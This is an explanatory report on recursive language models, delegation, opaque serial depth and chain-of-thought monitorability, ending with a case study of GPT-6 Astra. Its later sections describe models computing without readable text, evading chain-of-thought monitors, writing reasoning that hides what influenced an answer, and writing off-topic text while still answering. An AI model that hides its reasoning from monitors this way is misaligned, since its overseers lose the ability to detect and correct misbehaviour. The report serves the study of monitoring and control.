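Most practical tasks don't come already divided into parts, and developers increasingly let the model divide them. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for texts too long for a model to read. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python environment. The main model, called the root, at first receives little more than the text's length and instructions for accessing it. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The code stores the results in further variables, and the root receives only shortened printouts.

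They tested this with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the other calls. One task was to answer questions from 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 could take in at once. The recursive system answered 91.3% correctly at an average cost of $0.99 per question. Feeding all the documents to GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 if they had fitted. The separate calls contributed little to this result, since a version that could run code but not make those calls reached 88.0%.

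Further calls mattered more when the model had to understand every line. One such task was to list all pairs of users whose questions fell into certain categories. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, the version with code but no further calls scored 43.9, and the recursive system scored 58.0. Allowing calls to make their own calls, up to three levels deep, raised the recursive system's score to 76.0.

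Another experiment compared splits the model devised with splits guided by people, using LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on each other. The hints in the last column were to list the parts, copy each one word for word into a separate call, check each result, and build the answer from the stored results.

| Problems | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, no hints | Recursive, with hints |
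|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the recursive system did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics and computer science. Its large gains in logic and chess may not have come from splitting the problems, because it could also write code to solve them. Similar hints raised the score of GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics from 26.0% to 37.0% but lowered it in the other four subjects, and its overall score fell to 28.6%. Outside mathematics, hints helped only when the model could hand the parts to separate calls. The hints supplied a general method for problems that already contained the parts, whereas the instructions for MAKER supplied the split itself.

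### Models that had to learn to delegate

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, removed the programming environment and gave models only two tools. One reads a chosen stretch of a long document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model with any instruction the first copy writes. The new copy sees only that instruction and some general background, and returns only its final answer. Each copy can hold up to 8,000 tokens.

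Untrained models made poor use of these tools. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only occasionally. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document in one context, even when it could not fit, or passed the original question unchanged to a new copy, which added a call to the record but no reasoning step. Claude Opus 4.6 did divide documents into ranges, but it delegated so much that a test of 100 questions cost $300, and its counts were still too high.

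Sandlund then trained the Qwen model on demonstrations of good splits, which newer Claude models had generated. One task is to count the sections of a document that contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. No single copy can read the whole document, so the first copy has to work out that every section needs two tallies and tell the others to collect them. When order does not matter, the demonstrations halve the document repeatedly and add up the results. When order matters, each copy reads the next part, updates a running result and passes the rest on.

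The trained model averaged 56.1% on questions about documents of 80,000 tokens, compared with 53.9% for GPT-5.4 reading the whole document at once. At 160,000 tokens it scored 46.4% against GPT-5.4's 55.6%, and at 320,000 the two were almost level. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, so the safest conclusion is that a small model with short contexts came close to a much stronger one on long documents.

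Some of its splits lost information. In finding the most common words in a text, accuracy fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this to a strategy that discards some of the counts when combining them. A word that is common in the whole document may not stand out in any one part, and if a copy leaves it out of its reply, the copies above cannot recover it.

Sandlund also tried to improve the model further by rewarding good results, but the model settled on simpler strategies that did worse. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to reward. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses a second model as a judge, which marks a subtask as failed if the delegation was useless, even when the final answer is right. The judge gives no credit for just rewording the task for another copy.

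Newer models still differ widely in how readily they delegate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked models to review large collections of files, without telling them whether to split the work. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, while Claude Opus 5 never did. A developer who leaves that choice to the model may therefore get no separate calls.

### Why the messages are not a full record

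Systems that split work for performance produce a lot of text that people can read: the instructions to each call, the replies and sometimes the code that combines them. Several features of these systems make it unsafe to treat this text as a complete account of how they reached their answers.

The root can give an answer that doesn't use the other calls' results. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the open model Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users. It had other calls sort 787 questions into categories, used code to find the 131 users who met the condition, and stored the list of pairs. It then repeated the work several times and finally wrote its own answer without using the stored list. That answer was wrong. Anyone who checked only the calls and the code would have expected a different answer.

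The messages may also not show why the root made the requests it did. One question was who had won the beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew, with neither the stew nor the town named. GPT-5 began by searching the documents for "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "Agoo", a town in the Philippines. Both guesses were right and led it to the winner. The names came from its training, and neither the code nor the calls show how it got to them from the clues.

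Replies often contain a result without the reasoning behind it. The hints for LongCoT-mini required each call to return only the final value, with "No prose, no derivation". In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a call likewise returns only its answer, because the design is meant to keep the root's context short. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a web research system, requires sources in each report because the main model has no access to a helper's reasoning and could not otherwise distinguish a well-supported claim from an invented one.

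A developer can log everything each call writes, but a single call may do a lot of work. Each call in MAKER moves one disk, while a call in a recursive language model may read 500,000 characters or solve a competition problem, and all the earlier doubts about written reasoning apply inside that call. There can also be too many calls for a person to read, since Qwen3-Coder sometimes made thousands of them for one simple question.

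Developers who want performance also have little reason to keep the calls isolated. The helpers in *Hermes* (2026) never see the original problem, which saves space. But *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives every worker the original question as well as its own step, and still finds that a single model does better when both setups are allowed the same amount of written reasoning. If that holds more widely, a developer who cares only about accuracy would add the question to every call or stop splitting such tasks.

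One of the hints for LongCoT-mini is that the root should assemble the final answer only by looking up stored results, without recalculating anything. This would help someone who wants the messages to determine the answer. A program could enforce the rule more reliably than an instruction, as with the checklists that Somov and colleagues tested.

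## Measuring how much a model can compute between written words

A network's design limits how much it can compute before it writes its next word. Splitting a task among separate calls restricts what each call can see but does not lower this limit. In 2026, two research groups proposed ways to calculate the limit.

### Why long chains have to pass through the text

In an ordinary transformer with 60 layers, each layer can use results from the layers below it, for the current token and all earlier ones, because the model stores those results. Information can therefore pass from one token to the next without being written down, but only to higher layers. A result from layer 40 is available to layers 41 and above at every later token, but never to layer 10. A chain of dependent steps that stays inside the network therefore ends at the top layer, however many tokens the model writes.

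To continue a chain of computation from the first layer, the model has to write a token, which carries little information. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token can carry less than 17 bits, while the state of the model's top layer consists of 1,536 numbers.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, base a safety argument on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If a model has to write out long chains of reasoning, misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning should leave traces in the text. They distinguish this need from a mere tendency to think out loud, which a model might lose in training or override once it detects that somebody is reading.

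A model could still keep the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the readable text. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

### What circuit theory adds

Computer scientists have made the argument more exact by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which computes one output value from its inputs. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the final output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written reasoning can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If it can also write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with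 the length of the input (as its square or cube, for example), it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, at least with one idealised form of attention.

The proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows the reason most clearly. The model simulates a circuit by writing one token for each gate. For each token, it looks up the gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written, computes the gate's output and writes it down. That output then enters the network at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again to process it. T written tokens can therefore simulate a circuit of T gates, however deep the circuit is. This works only if the tokens record the results, which is how the paper explains an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of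 dots did no better than one that answered at once.

They also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. One task was to track five objects through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle solved the task even with few layers. Another task was repeated squaring. Starting from 3 and keeping only the remainder after division by 101 gives the sequence 9, 81, 97, 16. For suitable large divisors, cryptographers believe that nobody can find a late term without working through the earlier ones. A transformer with a single layer can find it by writing down every term.

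In this theory, a few written words add almost nothing to what a model can compute. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 different texts, and a wide enough network could work through all of them in parallel. If the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model can therefore solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), such a model still could not decide whether one point can be reached from another along one-way streets, given standard assumptions. For longer texts, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of written steps lets transformers solve more problems.

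All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they cannot show where a particular model will fail. For example, two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle, so a network could reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds of pairing, and 60 layers may well be enough for that. The theorem only rules out a single fixed depth that works for lists of every length. It also rests on a conjecture about shallow circuits. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved that fixed-depth circuits are weaker than polynomial-time computers. They say a central challenge for the field is to relate such worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models.

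### Counting the longest path without words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantify the argument for a particular network with a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat everything the system computes as one large circuit, in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the input and every token it writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next.

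The formal definition begins with the depth of a function f that a network computes:

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit

A system's opaque serial depth is the largest depth needed to compute any readable point from the readable points before it. The depth for each point is that of the shallowest circuit that can compute it, so a wasteful program doesn't count as deep. The number of gates in the circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Otherwise, a huge table with the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow.

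Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The output only multiplies and adds.

- A neuron in the first layer has one input, so it needs one multiplication and one step to replace negative values, for a depth of 2.
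- A neuron in the second layer has four inputs. The four multiplications happen side by side and add 1. The sum adds 2, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two totals. Replacing negative values adds 1, for a depth of 4.
- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening the network would increase this number slowly, because adding n numbers takes only about log₂ n rounds.

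Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network in practice, so the published figures are upper bounds. These are the bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Nearly all of the difference in depth comes from the number of layers, each of which adds between 170 and 190. Context length adds little. For the smallest model, the bound on depth is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so a context of 32,768 tokens adds only 120.

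Counting by hand takes hours, so the researchers also published a program that does it in seconds. Its figures are about 28% too high because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for any token. Its depth was 4,096 by the program's count, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the gap arises because the mixture-of-experts model has fewer layers, 28 instead of 48, and a much shorter context. But the comparison suggests that developers can add a lot of capacity in parallel without increasing the depth of computation between words.

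### Designs with longer silent paths

Other designs let information return to earlier layers, or pass from token to token, without becoming text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how depth grows in several of them. In the table, L is the number of layers, S is the number of tokens, d is the number of values that represent each token, and N is the number of reasoning steps not written in words.

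| Design | What can pass on without becoming text | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Stored results, which only higher layers can use | L × (log S + log d) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that the network updates at every token | (L + S) × log d |
| Continuous thought | The top layer's numbers, which take the place of a written token | L × N × (log S + log d) |
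| Black-box memory | Stored numbers that later runs can read and rewrite | No limit |
| Text diffusion | Nothing, if people can read every draft | One run of the network |

In a recurrent network, a path of computation can move up through the layers or along from token to token. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, it can make 100,060 moves, compared with 60 in an ordinary transformer. This bound is too high for some popular recurrent designs. A program can sum a thousand numbers by updating a running total a thousand times, but adding them in pairs takes only ten rounds. The updates in Mamba and DeltaNet, two recurrent designs for language models, can be rearranged in a similar way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts them as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

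Continuous thought is the clearest departure from written reasoning. In Coconut, a design that Meta published in 2024, the model feeds its top layer's state directly back to the first layer as the next input. It can repeat this many times without writing anything until the answer. Each repetition adds the depth of a full forward pass.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so two loops double the depth. In theory, such loops could replace written reasoning altogether. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of repetitions. When repetitions grow only logarithmically, the looped model can do strictly more than a chain of thought. One variant lets early loops read the stored results of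 later loops at previous tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this makes the model's depth grow with every token, as in a recurrent network.

A text diffusion model begins with a blank or scrambled text and rewrites all of it in several passes. If people can read each draft, the longest stretch of computation without readable text is a single pass. But if one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Some diffusion models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, also carry internal numbers from one pass to the next along with the draft, which makes that stretch much longer.

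### A version that developers could report before training

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that a company could calculate from its plans, before it trains a model. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they did the work, published a first version on its blog in September 2026, and the full paper followed in November. Their main contribution is a rule for which points count as readable bottlenecks. A point counts if it meets these conditions:

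- The model first learned to produce material that people can understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that early training, plus a few special markers with a known purpose. This excludes raw internal numbers, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for instance by encoding its internal state as text and decoding it again.

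They also say that training must not pass gradients back through the tokens, because the gradients would adjust them in tiny steps to suit the next layer, and the tokens would lose their ordinary meaning.

They call the result NLS depth, for natural-language-rooted node-separated depth. For an ordinary transformer it is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of products, which accounts for most of the depth in each layer.

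Suppose a model has 60 layers, a width of d = 8,192 and a context of S = 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of d and S are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context would add 60, and doubling the width would add 240. Running the layers twice for each token would double the depth to 10,320. If the model takes 1,000 reasoning steps without words, the depth rises to about 5.2 million.

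The two groups count depth differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954. Sheffield and colleagues let each gate apply any function to two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several, and they run more operations in parallel. They suggest that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, counted by the same rules.

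Text passed between calls also counts as a readable bottleneck, so MAKER, which used more than three million calls to solve a puzzle, has the same depth as one forward pass of the model it ran on. Delethink's cuts leave the depth almost unchanged because its ordinary model already had a bottleneck at every token. Short contexts and separate calls control which information reaches the answer, while depth measures only how long a chain of computation can grow before some of it has to appear as text.

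Depth has grown slowly. Among the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, it rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, so a model needs about 16 times as many parameters to become twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing at their historical rate, depth would double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The depth of closed models is harder to judge, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping the layers twice would add as much depth as several years of ordinary growth, and continuous thought would add far more.

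### What developers give up by keeping the path short

An ordinary transformer can carry out very long chains of steps by writing them down, so a developer who avoids deeper designs mainly loses efficiency. The full-bandwidth transformer provides some of the best evidence on how much. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, kept the written token and added a second channel beside it. The input for each new token is

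(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

Here h is the top layer's state from the previous token, and e represents the token the model just wrote. W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The written token thus sets how much of each part of the old state gets through. For each token, this uses less than 1% of the compute of a forward pass.

The new channel does not increase the total depth of the computation, because in both designs T tokens take T passes through the layers, one after another. In an ordinary transformer, every return to the first layer goes through a readable token, but the full-bandwidth design has a path that returns without one each time. By the Redwood formula, one pass through Wang and colleagues' 24-layer model has a depth of 1,776, and over a full context of 8,192 tokens that path reaches a depth of about 14.5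 million.

The models have one billion parameters. Three-quarters of their training used the ordinary method, and the feedback was added only at the end. The table shows scores after further training to follow instructions. The full-bandwidth model was trained on 400 billion tokens, and the programming tests allow three attempts.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Feedback switched off | Feedback switched on | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
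|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

Switching on the feedback raised the same model's scores by about two points on average. Wang and colleagues estimate that the design matches or approaches an ordinary model trained on about 1.5 times as much text. But training this version also took 1.5 times as much computing power as training an ordinary model on the same text, so a developer with plenty of text could probably get much of the improvement by training an ordinary model for longer. The design is more attractive when good text is scarce, or when the cost of running the model matters more than the cost of training it.

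The feedback also tended to shorten the written reasoning when the model had not seen examples of how to reason. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because the model can keep intermediate results in its internal state. The effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the training examples came from models that had to write everything out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and suggest monitors that read the internal state directly.

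Newer work has found slightly larger gains. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every part of the network read the previous token's results from its own depth and above, and also sent the top state back to the input. In a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seventeen tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more computation per token. A smaller model matched an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as much text. The design also had a lower prediction error than the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes they tried.

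The seemingly modest loss of about two points from keeping the reasoning in text was measured on models that are tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues expect larger networks to gain more, because their top layers contain richer information, but this is untested. Competition may also push developers towards deeper designs before anyone tests it. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini already runs its middle layers three times for each token.

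### What a depth figure leaves out

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Some designs feed back a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these blends as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's language training never included such blends. Over 1,000 steps, this difference alone would make their figures differ by a factor of about 1,000.

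Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide such cases. The first is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the material at that point. The second is to ask whether training rewarded the model there for writing as people do or only for reaching right answers. Neither gives a sharp boundary, and the first requires a finished model.

The Redwood rule is easier to apply, but it counts text as readable even when nobody can read it, so the depth stays the same if training on right answers turns the reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately because a company cannot know in advance what its training will do to the text. They considered also requiring readable reasoning, but feared that companies would then train models to write reasoning that looks clean but no longer reflects what the model is doing. A low depth therefore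 ensures that long chains of computation pass through tokens, but not that a person could follow them.

Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A group of AI agents that exchanged internal states instead of messages could do far more hidden computation than a single model with the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total amount of hidden computation.

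Some of the depth comes from calculations that do no reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeats a small balancing calculation many times in each layer, which adds 200 to the depth per layer and 12,200 over its 61 layers. Each calculation works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues consider the resulting high figure a flaw in their definition. They take the higher depth of another open model, Kimi-K3, more seriously because it comes from a recurrent form of attention that could contribute to reasoning.

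Even a path that could carry reasoning may go largely unused. A test by Wang and colleagues suggests this, though its purpose was to recover a full-bandwidth model's internal states from its written text without repeating every step in order. They used four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, so the silent path ran through hundreds of passes. Three passes over the whole text, each handling all the tokens at once, reproduced the states almost as closely as rounding errors allowed, and the model's preferred next token matched at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can carry the feedback over only a few tokens, so this model seems to have made little use of longer silent chains. Its training had never used more than three passes, and a model trained with more might learn to use longer chains.

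Developers can train an ordinary transformer to do several steps of its written reasoning within one forward pass. The model then writes less and does more of its reasoning unwritten, but its depth does not change. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ widely in how much they can work out without writing, and only tests of the trained models can show the difference.

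## GPT-6 Astra and the growth of reasoning without text

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company says the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. But without writing anything down, Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems than the model it replaced. It is therefore a good case for asking whether a limit on depth keeps written reasoning necessary as models improve.

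### What the press reported and what OpenAI confirmed

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would leave less of its "thinking" visible. The technique was the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth.

Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. The model passes its input through 22 layers, then passes the result through the same layers again. It does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 44-layer model but stores only half as many layer weights. Its developers found that a third pass helped too little to justify the extra computation.

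Astra uses looping but still writes out reasoning before it answers. The loops run inside the computation of each token, so they affect how much the model can work out before each word of that reasoning. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that a looped model produces nothing in ordinary language except its final answer, which is misleading in Astra's case.

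OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra uses loops. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, responded to the report by saying on social media that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from the days before the release, guesses at three or four loops. If one pass were half as deep as GPT-4, four loops would make Astra twice as deep as GPT-4, which is the top of Pachocki's range.

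OpenAI confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers gave each model a task and had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first had done. In one kind of test, they added a hint to the task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. A monitor that read only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of text.

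Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes little or none. When the researchers compared long texts of similar length, the gap mostly closed. It persisted in a few tests, including one on health questions. In that test, the researchers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning justified those answers on grounds that looked independent of the change. Bürger and colleagues found similar omissions in a far smaller model. Monitors that saw only the models' actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, so the decline is mainly in how much the written reasoning helps monitors.

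The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra before its release and contributed its findings to the system card. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases that had no clear meaning.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote that request.

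### Measuring how far a model gets without writing

A no-CoT time horizon expresses the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning as the time a person would need for them. Researchers collect problems and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then make the model answer at once, for example with a single number, so that it cannot move its working into the answer. Finally they fit a curve to the results and find the length of problem at which the model succeeds half the time. A common choice of curve is

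P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the person's time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as problems get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 2, the model solves 80% of problems half as long as its horizon, 20% of those twice as long, and about 1% of those ten times as long.

AISI measured this on mathematics competition problems. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, up more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. With an illustrative value of 2 for b, the chance of solving a problem that takes a person 15 minutes would have risen from 5% to 81%.

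AISI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the training data included a problem and its solution, a model may reproduce the memorized answer, which takes little hidden reasoning even if the problem would take a student a long time. AISI also had limited time, did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

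OpenAI's own tests make it less likely that contamination explains everything. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks that required it to answer immediately with a number. OpenAI does not report its own time horizon estimate. It also has no plans to offer customers a version with reasoning switched off, so the relevant measure in deployment is how often Astra skips or shortens its reasoning when it could have written more, as it did in the monitoring tests.

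In December, AISI published a broader study of what makes models possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. No model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. This agrees with the September result but is not an independent check, because both come from the same institute.

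The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor guide to how many steps the network carries out. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but someone who knows that the sum is 100 × 101 / 2 needs only one multiplication and one division. A model that has learned many such shortcuts can use a fairly short calculation to solve problems that take a person half an hour.

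### Why better models need less text

Some of the growth may come from greater depth. Gould and colleagues studied no-CoT time horizons in *Think Fast* (June 2026), and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on that research, gives one of its estimates: a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that relationship held throughout, the horizon would grow as

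h ∝ L^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ L^2.6

where L is the number of layers. Twice as many layers would then give a horizon about six times as long, and the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about 2.3 times as many. On this estimate, a factor of two in depth is not a small difference.

The estimate comes from open models that also differ in other ways, and the researchers are not very confident in the exact number. Running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced.

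Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also get better at reasoning without text as they get better at predicting text. Prediction is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text) improves reasoning without CoT. Some changes to the architecture also improve it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity reason better without CoT, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

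A correlation does not show how better prediction produces this ability, but there is one possible mechanism. Much of the text that models learn from gives results without the working, as in the answers at the back of a textbook. To predict such a result, a model has to remember it or work it out silently. The better it gets at predicting these passages, the less it needs to write when asked the same kind of question.

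This fits Pachocki's view that monitoring written reasoning is getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

Astra also has much more control than earlier models over the form of its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about that reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in control, and found that this control rose along with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

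One of OpenAI's examples suggests how the two are connected. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The question needs only recall, so the answer didn't depend on the text, and the text could be about anything.

Whether a task requires written reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task. With b at 2, the chance of success without text falls below 1%, the strict threshold of Bürger and colleagues, for problems about ten times as long as the model's horizon. For Sol, that means problems that would take a person more than about 36 minutes, and for Astra, more than about five hours. Few competition problems take that long. So a set of problems that needed written reasoning from one model may not need it from the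 next, even if both models have the same depth.

Astra still needs written reasoning for harder tasks. In OpenAI's tests, it could not do long hidden calculations without a monitor noticing. OpenAI infers that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks a model can do without written reasoning, but the number of such tasks is increasing as the time horizon grows.

A developer can slow the growth of reasoning without text by using a weaker model and letting it write more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. This approach uses more computation for each answer.

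### A depth setting that developers could raise

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed Pachocki's openness about depth but doubted that it settled much. He said Astra might have a "dial" for depth, currently set low, that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether the model could already run at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and perform correspondingly better. He also asked whether its ability to reason without text was above the existing trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more loops in a later model.

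AISI's results suggest that the answer to the question about the trend is yes, at least in mathematics. The other two questions are harder to answer from outside. An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, and adding more makes it slower and more expensive to train. A looped model can train mostly with few loops and then run with more. Geiping and colleagues did this in 2025 with Huginn, the research model whose design The Information compared with Astra's. Huginn rarely ran 64 loops in training but could use that many effectively afterwards.

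Since then, most larger looped models have used fewer loops.

| Model | Parameters | Passes through the looped layers |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion | 2 |

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites this pattern as a reason to be somewhat less concerned. According to its survey of the research, one group found that ordinary looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A language model compiled the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. However, Raschka's account of Nanbeige also reports that the gains fall off after two passes.

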